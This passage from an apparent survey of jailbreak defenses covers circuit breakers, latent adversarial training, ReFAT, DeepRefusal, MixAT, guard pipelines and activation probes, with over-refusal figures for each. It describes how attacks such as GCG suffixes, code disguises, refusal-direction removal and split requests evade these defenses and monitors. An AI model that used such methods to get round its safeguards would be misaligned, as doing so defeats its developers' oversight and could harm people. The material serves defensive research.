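| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |

R2D2 was trained on GCG attacks and did slightly better against them than rerouting, but PAIR still succeeded against R2D2 60 percent of the time. Rerouting was trained without any attacks, although Zou and colleagues used some saved attack prompts to choose its settings. The last two rows show internal representation attacks, which no input filter could have reduced. The same 20 minutes of training reduced their success about as much as it reduced that of the text attacks.

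Usefulness hardly changed. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, which grades chat answers out of 10, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues also measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2 to 6.2 percent and Mistral's from 2.0 to 3.4 percent, while Mistral's rate with R2D2 was 10.6 percent.

They also tested the method against attacks that use images instead of text. Images optimized to jailbreak a model that accepts pictures succeeded on 91 percent of requests before rerouting and 14 percent after. To test AI agents, they forced the model to begin its reply with a tool call. It then carried out 82 percent of harmful requests before rerouting and 14 percent after. For both tests, they had added harmful examples of the relevant kind to the circuit breaker set.

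Developers still have to choose which kinds of harm to train against. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model resisted attacks in its own category well. Protection against other categories depended on how similar they were to the trained one, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalized less than training on a broad one such as illegal activities. The method therefore requires a list of harms instead of a longer list of attacks, but attacks can still succeed if that list omits a kind of harm.

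A simpler internal defense monitors the model without changing it. Zou and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to recognize harmful activations, and stopped the reply if a probe flagged any token. Across five test settings on Llama-3, the better probe cut the average attack success rate from 32.6 to 6.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for rerouting. The attackers did not know about the probe, which made the test easy.

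Circuit breakers have done worse against newer attacks than they did in the 2024 tests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested them against CodeAttack, which presents a harmful request as a programming task. CodeAttack succeeded on 46 percent of requests to Llama-3 with circuit breakers, compared with 87 percent without them.

### Latent adversarial training

Rerouting tells the model where its harmful activations must not point. Latent adversarial training (LAT) specifies only what the model should say, and trains it to say that while an adversary interferes with its activations. In the version that Casper and colleagues tested, the objective is

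min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

Here f and g are again the parts of the model before and after the attacked activations, θ is the weights, y is the desired answer, and L measures how far the output is from y. The inner maximization finds the change δ to those activations, of length at most ε, that increases L the most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the output as close to y as possible despite that change.

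Casper and colleagues wanted models to withstand inputs that developers had failed to anticipate. They trained models against changes to their internal activations as a substitute for those inputs, not because they expected an attacker to have access to the activations. The benefit over adversarial training on inputs was large for an image classifier facing 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack, but about 1 percent, on a combined measure of accuracy and robustness, for a text classifier facing human-written adversarial examples. Some configurations strengthened a trojan, a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted in a language model.

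The adversary in that version is untargeted, because any departure from the right answer counts as success. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a goal. Each of their training examples has a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ, and training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and find the δ that makes the harmful answer most likely, by minimizing L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).
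2. Keep that δ in place and adjust the weights to make the refusal likely, by minimizing L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

The adversary changes the activations only at the positions of the request, not the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate limit on the length of the change at each layer. The model also trains on harmless conversations, between the adversarial training steps or alongside them, to stay useful.

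The experiment on Llama-3-8B compared the original model, a version with further refusal training, and a version with refusal training plus adversarial training at both the embeddings and the deeper layers. Attack success rates, MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) scores and compliance rates are percentages.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | With embedding training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
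| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (an older token search) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG suffix | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench, one turn, out of 1 | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Training compute, relative | 0 | 1 | 9 |

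Refusal training alone produced much of the improvement, but it made PAIR slightly more successful, which the adversarial training corrected. The last column does not isolate the effect of LAT, because that model also trained against changes to its token embeddings. On Llama-2, training against embedding changes without LAT had already reduced PAIR's success rate to 3.0 percent and GCG's to 1.9 percent, so LAT had little room to improve on them. The true success rates may also be lower than those in the table, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automatic grader marked as harmful were not harmful.

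Their experiment on backdoors separates the contribution of LAT more clearly. They took five models that answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger, and tried to remove this behavior without knowing the trigger. A reward model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. For the trigger "SpyL4bb", the average score was −6.95 at the start, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after the same training with LAT. The researchers needed general examples of harmful text but no example of the input that set off the behavior, which is close to what supporters of internal defenses claim for jailbreaks.

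Sheshadri and colleagues still found readable prompts by hand that jailbroke their Llama-3 model. In one, the user mentions studying twentieth-century history at school, asks about the history of Molotov cocktails, and then asks how to make one.

The training also transfers poorly to a different kind of internal attack. When Yu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the LAT-trained Llama-3, it answered 45 percent of harmful requests, compared with 53 percent for the original model. Xie and colleagues measured a rate of 91 percent for their LAT-trained model, almost the same as with no defense. Removing a direction at every layer can be a much larger change than those used in training, which probably explains why so little of the protection carried over.

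### Refusal feature adversarial training

In LAT, the search for δ takes most of the computing time. Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, replaces that search with a change calculated in advance. It deletes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. If text attacks work by suppressing that direction, deleting it should imitate them all.

The loss has three parts:

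loss = −p · log π(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) · log π(refusal | harmful request) − log π(helpful answer | harmless request),

averaged over the training examples, where π is the model's probability for the reply and p is the share of harmful requests on which the deletion applies. Training changes the model's weights and so its refusal direction. Every four steps, ReFAT therefore computes the direction again from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Once training is over, the model runs normally with nothing removed.

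Yu and colleagues tested whether deleting the refusal direction approximates the worst possible change by comparing that direction with 99 random directions of the same length. By their measure, refusal directions taken from the last few layers came close to the worst case. The comparison is weak, though, because a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions seldom has any particular effect. A search like the one in LAT would have been a harder test.

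The next table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. A forward pass runs the model on an example, and a backward pass computes the gradient. The last column is the total number of forward and backward passes per training step.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Direction removed | XSTest compliance | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 | 0 |
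| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 2 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 | 90.2 | 2,572 |
| Embedding changes (CAT) | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 96.6 | 22 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 22 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 2.5 |

ReFAT defends against text attacks about as well as the other two methods that train on internal changes, doing better on PAIR and slightly worse on GCG. It stands out because it resists removal of the refusal direction, which it was trained to do, and because it uses less compute. It needs about a ninth as many passes as LAT and about a thousandth as many as R2D2.

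The gains were larger on models that were more vulnerable to begin with. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of GCG attacks fell from 63.5 to 16.6 percent and that of PAIR attacks from 69.7 to 21.8 percent, while compliance with XSTest's harmless requests fell from 92.4 to 88.4 percent. On Gemma-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 61.4 to 11.6 percent and PAIR's from 38.4 to 8.8 percent, with almost no change in compliance.

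The GCG attacks that still worked on the ReFAT-trained Llama-3 often made it answer in another language or register, such as Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the harmless instructions they used to compute the refusal direction, which are nearly all in standard English, and recommend a more varied set.

Yi and colleagues got mixed results when they used ReFAT as a baseline for their own method. On Llama-3, it stopped GCG completely and reduced PAIR's success rate from 62.4 to 23.9 percent. But an attack that combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens still succeeded on 88 percent of requests, down from 92. On Mistral, PAIR's success rate fell only from 85.5 to 72.3 percent, a far smaller drop than Yu and colleagues had reported. Researchers tend to tune a rival method less carefully than their own, which may account for part of the difference.

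### DeepRefusal

In 2025 Xie and colleagues changed two things about this approach with a method called DeepRefusal. They compute a single refusal direction before training and keep it fixed, and they randomly choose whether to delete it at each layer and token, so the model has to be able to recover its refusal from many different points. They also start some training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and train the model to switch to a refusal.

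On Llama-3-8B, the defense cut the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 7 percent to zero, of GCG from 24 to 2 percent, and of CodeAttack from 87.1 to 0.2 percent. Attacks that removed the refusal direction succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, down from 92.5 percent. Harmful requests in five languages other than English, including Tamil and Marathi, succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, down from 20 to 29 percent.

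DeepRefusal's protection varied by model. On Mistral, CodeAttack succeeded on 73.5 percent of requests after DeepRefusal, close to the 77.5 percent after refusal training alone, while circuit breakers reduced its success rate to 15.4 percent. DeepRefusal also lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94, a larger drop than refusal training alone caused.

Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3 with each half of the method by itself. The numbers are attack success rates in percent.

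| Training | GCG | Prefilled answer | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful openings only | 50.0 | 3.0 | 77.7 |
| Random deletion only | 50.0 | 83.7 | 0.0 |
| Both | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Each half of the defense protected against the attack it imitated but did little against the other attack. GCG, a text attack that neither half imitates exactly, succeeded half the time against either half alone and almost never against the two combined. This counts against the idea that deleting one direction stands in for every text attack. A GCG suffix is optimized to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, so the model may also need training to stop after a bad start.

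### Target-free latent alignment

In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) think that all these methods train against too narrow a set of failures. Targeted LAT pushes the model toward one harmful answer written in advance, and deleting the refusal direction tends to produce plain compliance. Real jailbreaks also get models to play a character, write code or answer in another language.

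Their adversary searches for 64 different vectors at once, without a target harmful answer. It adds each vector to the layer 10 activations on a batch of harmful requests and records the average shift in the layer 20 activations. The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix C, and the adversary adjusts the vectors to maximize the nuclear norm of C, the sum of its singular values.

The nuclear norm is larger when the shifts differ in direction. For two shifts of length 1, it is about 1.41 if they point the same way (singular values √2 and 0) and 2 if they are perpendicular (both singular values 1). The adversary therefore gains by making the shifts long and different from one another. Because each column is an average over several requests, a vector scores well only if it moves all of them in a similar way.

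This objective does not refer to harm, but it still produces harmful answers. In one run, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17 percent to about 70 percent within ten steps. The resulting vectors led the model to respond with role-play, code, foreign-language text and direct compliance. The model is then trained to refuse harmful requests when these vectors are applied, and to answer harmless ones as the original model would.

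Chen and colleagues compared the methods on seven text attacks. The table gives their average StrongREJECT scores for Llama-3-8B. These scores measure how harmful the answers are and are not attack success rates.

| Attack | No defense | Targeted LAT | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 29.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| TAP | 21.2 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| AutoDAN | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
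| GPTFuzz | 11.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Few-shot | 12.2 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Translation | 10.0 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| CodeChameleon | 22.3 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 8.3 |

The four methods perform similarly against most attacks. The exception is CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and wraps it in code. The three older methods hardly reduced its success rate, while the target-free method cut it by more than half. DeepRefusal had almost eliminated CodeAttack on the same model, so resistance to one code-based attack is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to another.

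A further experiment on Qwen2.5-7B supports the variety explanation. Chen and colleagues generated 512 vectors and trained one model on all of them and another on the 64 that differed most. The two models were equally robust, and both were much more robust than a model trained with one targeted vector.

They acknowledge a limit of every form of LAT, including theirs. Adding a vector explores only straight-line moves away from the original activation, but real jailbreaks probably reach states that no such move approximates well.

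### Over-refusal

The over-refusal rates reported for these methods depend heavily on who measured them and how. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that versions of Llama-3-8B declined in five tests. OR-Bench, like XSTest, consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Defense | WildChat, Zou and colleagues | XSTest, Yu and colleagues | XSTest and OR-Bench, Xie and colleagues | OR-Bench, Yi and colleagues | OR-Bench, Chen and colleagues |
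|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.8 | – | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 6.2 | – | 16.5 | 13.3 | – |
| Targeted LAT | – | 2.0 | 28.5 | 44.6 | 38.4 |
| ReFAT | – | 2.4 | – | 29.2 | 29.9 |
| DeepRefusal | – | – | 29.0 | – | 32.3 |
| Target-free | – | – | – | – | 19.5 |

Yu and colleagues' test suggests that ReFAT and LAT don't make models refuse more harmless prompts. On OR-Bench, however, two separate groups found that ReFAT roughly tripled the refusal rate and that targeted LAT roughly quadrupled it. ReFAT's training data included 150 XSTest examples, which may have taught the model to handle that collection specifically. The target-free method has a similar advantage on OR-Bench, because Chen and colleagues trained with 1,000 harmless prompts from that benchmark. Even so, Mistral refused 4.2 percent of prompts with their method and 3.6 percent with ReFAT, compared with 1.2 percent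 when undefended.

Circuit breakers have the lowest rates in the tests that include them. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the method relying less on refusal, since it garbles harmful answers rather than training the model to decline more requests.

Yi and colleagues examined the model's activations to find the cause of over-refusal. Before adversarial training, the activations for harmless requests that sound dangerous are close to those for other harmless requests. Afterward, they lie between those for harmless and harmful requests, and the model starts to treat some of these harmless requests as harmful. Training the model to recognize disguised harmful requests seems to make it more likely to refuse harmless ones that share their features.

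Their own method, LATPC, adds a correction when the model is in use. A classifier at each layer detects these ambiguous requests and moves their activations back toward the harmless group. On Mistral, the correction reduced refusals of harmless requests from 83.1 to 45.0 percent but raised the success rate of the template attack from 10.7 to 26.4 percent.

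## The case for using both kinds of defense together

Perplexity filters let readable attacks through, and some requests that are reworded or disguised as code get past internal defenses. Researchers have tried two ways of using both kinds of defense together. One is to train a single model on reworded requests and on internal perturbations, so that the same weights resist both. The other is to run separate defenses in sequence, where one may catch what another missed.

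### Training one model on both kinds of attack

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) works like latent adversarial training, but perturbs a request's token embeddings instead of deeper activations. The perturbations are small, so the perturbed request is seldom close to a persuasive rewording. *MIXAT* describes a method, MixAT, that first rewords the request and then perturbs the embeddings of the reworded version.

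The rewordings come from PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), in which a language model rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. A request for an attack on a database, for example, becomes a question about how an ethical hacker would test its security. Write R(x) for the set of rewordings of a request x, and B(ε) for the set of embedding changes of length at most ε. MixAT draws its reworded attacks from

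R(x) + B(ε),

which means any rewording plus any small change. A variant called DualAT draws from

R(x) ∪ (x + B(ε)),

which means either an unperturbed rewording or a small change to the original request, but never the two combined.

Suppose the original request is at (0, 0) in a two-dimensional embedding space, a rewording is at (5, 0), and perturbations can move a point by at most ε = 1. DualAT trains on the rewording itself and on points within 1 of the original request, so it doesn't cover an attack at (5.5, 0.5). MixAT can cover that attack because it also perturbs rewordings, and the attack is about 0.7 from this one. By default, MixAT perturbs rewordings in half the training batches and original requests in the other half.

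In either method, training minimizes

loss = log P(harmful answer | attacked request) − log P(refusal | attacked request) − log P(ordinary answer | ordinary request),

where P is the model's probability for the answer. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

### The at-least-one success rate

An attacker needs only one method to work. *MIXAT* therefore reports an at-least-one attack success rate, which counts a request as broken if any attack in the test gets a harmful answer to it. If two attacks each break 10 percent of requests with no overlap, the at-least-one rate is 20 percent. The test combined plain requests with six kinds of text attack.

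The next table shows results for two open models, in percent. The CAT rows are for models that the MixAT researchers retrained themselves.

| Model | Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Handwritten | At least one | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | Rewordings only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
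| Zephyr-7B | DualAT | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rewordings only | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | DualAT | 10.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |

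DualAT is the closest thing to a direct test of whether the two kinds of attack need separate treatment, because it trains on each kind without combining them. On Zephyr, training on either kind alone left at least two thirds of requests open to some attack, and alternating between them reduced this to 22.5 percent. CAT, which trains on embedding changes, did well against GCG suffixes and poorly against PAIR's rewordings, while training on rewordings did the reverse. GCG is a text attack, yet CAT stopped it far better than training on other text did, so the gap that DualAT closes is not quite the one between text and activations.

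The further gain from combining the two kinds is less certain. The test used only 40 HarmBench requests, so the difference between DualAT and MixAT amounts to three requests on Zephyr and five on Llama-3. Better evidence comes from Zephyr models trained with nine different shares of rewordings, from 10 to 90 percent. MixAT had the lower at-least-one rate at every share except 70 percent, where it scored 20 percent and DualAT scored 15. DualAT's rate also varied much more across these settings, from 15 to 72.5 percent, compared with 5 to 22.5 percent for MixAT.

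Chance has a large effect on some of these numbers. In three rounds of attacks on each model, the attacks succeeded on 70, 40 and 55 percent of requests for one CAT model and 12.5, 17.5 and 15 percent for a MixAT model. The large gap held up in a check on 240 requests, where the rates were 56.2 percent for CAT and 6.7 percent for MixAT. That check left out GCG because it would have taken six days per model.

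A purely internal defense came closer on Llama-3. The model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained with latent adversarial training and released had an at-least-one rate of 40 percent, about the same as DualAT's. It complied with 63.6 percent of XSTest's harmless requests, nearly twice DualAT's share. But when the MixAT researchers repeated the training with the public code, the at-least-one rate was 67.5 percent. Either the released model benefited from settings that the code does not reproduce, or the method is sensitive to small differences in training.

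MixAT did well on most other models. On Qwen2.5-32B, the at-least-one rate was 82.5 percent after CAT, 100 percent after training on rewordings and 7.5 percent after MixAT. MixAT did less well on Mistral-7B, where the rate was 52.5 percent. Updating the attacks as the model changes during training also matters. A static version of MixAT, which computed all its attacks in advance on the original model, had a rate of 25 percent on Zephyr and 55 percent on Llama-3.

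GCG remained the most successful attack on the two MixAT models in the table. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples lowered the at-least-one rate to 7.5 percent on Zephyr and 15 percent on Llama-3. It also lengthened training on Zephyr from about 2 to 16 hours on one GPU and raised the estimated cost from $11 to $80.

### The cost in refusals

MixAT made Llama-3 much less helpful. Compliance with XSTest's harmless requests, which only sound dangerous, fell from 98 to 40 percent. Its MT-Bench score fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100, although its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by less than two points. A service that refused this often would be hard to sell, and some of the robustness may come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request.

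Perturbing the original requests may cause most of the over-refusal. When MixAT perturbed only rewordings on Zephyr, the model complied with 93.6 percent of XSTest, and the at-least-one rate was 12.5 percent. Training on unperturbed rewordings also left compliance high, while CAT, which perturbs only original requests, cut it in half. But the result for perturbing only rewordings comes from a single training run, and three runs of the default method with different random seeds gave compliance rates of 62.8, 74.0 and 88.4 percent. Developers can also scale down the weights that MixAT adds to a model, which restores some usefulness but loses some robustness.

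All the attacks in these tests change only the text. The results are evidence that training on internal perturbations protects against text attacks, but they don't show whether MixAT resists steering or deletion of the refusal direction.

### Stacking defenses in a pipeline

Most operators cannot retrain the model they use, but they can add defenses around it. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested how well 15 such defenses combine against 19 attacks. The defenses work at three stages of a pipeline. Input guards reject suspicious prompts, input modification adds to or alters the prompt, and output guards check the prompt and answer together and block harmful exchanges.

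They first ran every attack on undefended models and kept five that worked well. Two of the five use optimized suffixes. The others forbid the model to use refusal phrases, hide the request in a series of questions or a game, or have a language model rewrite it repeatedly. Each attack had between 5 and 80 attempts per request, and one success was enough. For each combination of defenses, Luo and Han then computed the average of

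(success rate without defense − success rate with defense) / success rate without defense

over the five attacks, on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. They measured usefulness on three newer models, as the percentage change in AlpacaEval win rate.

| Defenses | Cut in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
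| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| The same two and the perplexity filter | 90.2% | −12.1% |
| The same two and gpt-oss-safeguard | 94.2% | −9.9% |
| All four input guards | 95.4% | −11.5% |
| Recommended pipeline for security | 97.4% | −9.2% |

Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard are language models trained to recognize harmful or manipulative text. The recommended pipeline screens the input with Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, inserts a reminder in the prompt telling the model to behave responsibly, and checks the exchange with three output guards. It adds about two seconds to a response, and its guards have 43 billion parameters in total, several times as many as some of the models they protect.

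The perplexity filter's 19.2 percent comes almost entirely from one attack. It cut the success rate of a suffix attack called DSN from 93 to 1 percent on Vicuna, and did nothing against the other four. One of those four also ends in an optimized suffix, but places it in a long readable template, which probably lowers the average perplexity enough for the prompt to pass. A windowed filter might have caught it. Luo and Han dropped that filter and SmoothLLM before the attack tests because neither was among the four input guards that best preserved usefulness.

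Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together reduce attack success by 86.7 percent. Adding the filter raises the reduction to 90.2 percent, which eliminates about a quarter of the remaining successes, but the loss of usefulness grows from 9.6 to 12.1 percent. Some of the gain comes from the attack that rewrites the request repeatedly. Its success rate on Vicuna fell from 43 to 30 percent, although the filter alone had no effect on it. An attacker with 80 attempts can easily get around a filter that blocks only some of them, but blocking a few more matters when two other guards already block most.

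For an operator with enough memory, gpt-oss-safeguard is a better third guard because it raises the cut to 94.2 percent with almost no further loss of usefulness. Small differences in the usefulness column mean little, though. Adding a fourth guard to the three that include the filter appears to improve usefulness, even though giving the system another reason to block prompts should not.

The recommended pipeline also cut attack success on newer models, by 100 percent on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3 percent on Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. But it rejected about 8 percent of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with none before.

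Luo and Han's experiment supports layering, but only among defenses that handle text, because they excluded circuit breakers, adversarial training and every other method that needs access to the model. They also chose their attacks for success against undefended models, so no attack in the study was designed to get past a guard. The 97.4 percent figure is therefore an estimate for attackers who do not know about the pipeline.

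### When failure rates multiply

Advocates of layered defense often reason that if one layer misses 10 percent of attacks and another also misses 10 percent, only 1 percent get through both. In general,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Layer B's miss rate on the attacks that layer A misses equals its overall miss rate only if the two layers fail independently. Suppose 1,000 attacks arrive and each layer misses 100. If the layers fail independently, 10 attacks get past both. If they share a weakness, so that B misses half of what A misses, 50 get through. If both miss exactly the same attacks, 100 get through, as many as with one layer.

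Two layers can also stop more attacks than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose half of the 1,000 attacks are gibberish and half are readable. A filter stops all the gibberish but misses all 500 readable attacks. A model trained on readable attacks refuses all of those but complies with 250 of the gibberish ones. With miss rates of 50 and 25 percent, independent defenses would let 12.5 percent of attacks past both, but here none get through. This is the strongest argument for pairing a text defense with a different kind. However, it depends on the two defenses missing different attacks, which an attacker can change.

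Luo and Han's numbers allow a rough check of whether output guards fail independently. The attack that hides a request among other questions succeeded in 51.7 percent of runs on undefended Vicuna. With a single output guard, the success rate was 35.3 percent for Llama Guard 3, 15.5 percent for WildGuard and 34.5 percent for GuardReasoner. The guards thus let through about 68, 30 and 67 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If they failed independently, the three together would let through 0.68 × 0.30 × 0.67, or about 14 percent, for an overall success rate of 7 percent. The measured rate with all three was 13.5 percent, nearly twice as high.

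Against the attack that repeatedly rewrites requests, the same calculation predicts a rate of 0.8 percent, close to the measured 1.0 percent, so the guards failed almost independently. How much protection another layer adds therefore depends on the attack. All three guards are language models that read the same conversation, so a disguise that gets past one has a fair chance of getting past the others. A defense that reads activations might fail on different attacks.

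### Probes and text classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began with text classifiers alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, both trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic, the classifiers increased computation by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percent. Participants in a public contest to break the system found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many harmful questions.

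Later testing found two weaknesses, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across several code functions and ask the model to reassemble it, so the input looked harmless. An attacker could also have the model answer in riddles or code names, so the output looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. The new text classifier reads each answer together with the prompt.

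The new system also has a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. At each token t, the probe computes a score

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b,

where ψₜ joins the activations of all layers into one long vector, and W and b are learned. Training averages the score over 16 tokens, so one odd token does not trigger an alarm. It also gives more weight to tokens with high scores. Otherwise the probe would learn to suspect the harmless opening of every conversation that later turned harmful.

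The model produces its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

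final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to give −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score.

Cunningham and colleagues use this system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the text classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. They also paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the next table, a serious vulnerability means an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

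| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

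The saving in cost is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is harder to establish from so few vulnerabilities. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe. At the rate of the system with two text classifiers in sequence, they would have found about two. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in that much detail. The contest rules and half of the questions had changed since the tests of the first two systems, so comparisons with them are loose.

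A more direct comparison used about 7,000 saved exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. The probe alone did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did much better than either. Combining two text classifiers gave only a modest gain. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's ranking of the attacks correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than another text classifier's did, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. This likely explains the difference in gains, and it is the strongest evidence so far that a text defense and an internal one fail on somewhat different attacks. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

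### Probes in Gemini

Google has put probes into the public version of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested their probes alone and together with a language model that reads the prompt. The combined system accepts prompts with a low probe score, rejects those with a high one, and sends the rest to the language model. When that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system sent it about 8 percent of prompts and made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence is again stronger for the cost saving than for the gain in accuracy.

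The two components made different mistakes. On a collection of known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4 percent and Flash missed 8.7 percent. When another model worked the harmful request into a story, the probe missed 42.5 percent and Flash missed 20.7 percent. Flash also raised false alarms on 14.1 percent of harmless security questions, compared with 6.7 percent for the probe. Kramár and colleagues nonetheless report that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

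### What a cascade gives up

Calculations that assume independent layers do not apply to these systems. In Luo and Han's pipelines, any guard can block a prompt, so an attack has to evade them all, but each guard also adds its own false alarms. In Anthropic's cascade, the text classifier receives only what the probe forwards, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier.

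If the probe fails to pass on 2 percent of attacks and the second stage misses 5 percent of those it receives, the cascade misses 2 + 0.98 × 5, or 6.9 percent. If either stage could block an attack by itself and they failed independently, together they would miss 0.1 percent. In return, the cascade has few false alarms, because it blocks a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it. Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low because the second stage allows most of the exchanges the probe passes on.

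Anthropic has since added a check that does not depend on the probe. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude judge the safety of each conversation right after it responds. The system appends a short instruction, and the model reuses the computation it has already done on the conversation, so the check needs little extra compute. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with 1 percent false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also report that it uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Because the check runs after the response, it helps Anthropic find and stop abusive users but cannot block the answer it is judging.

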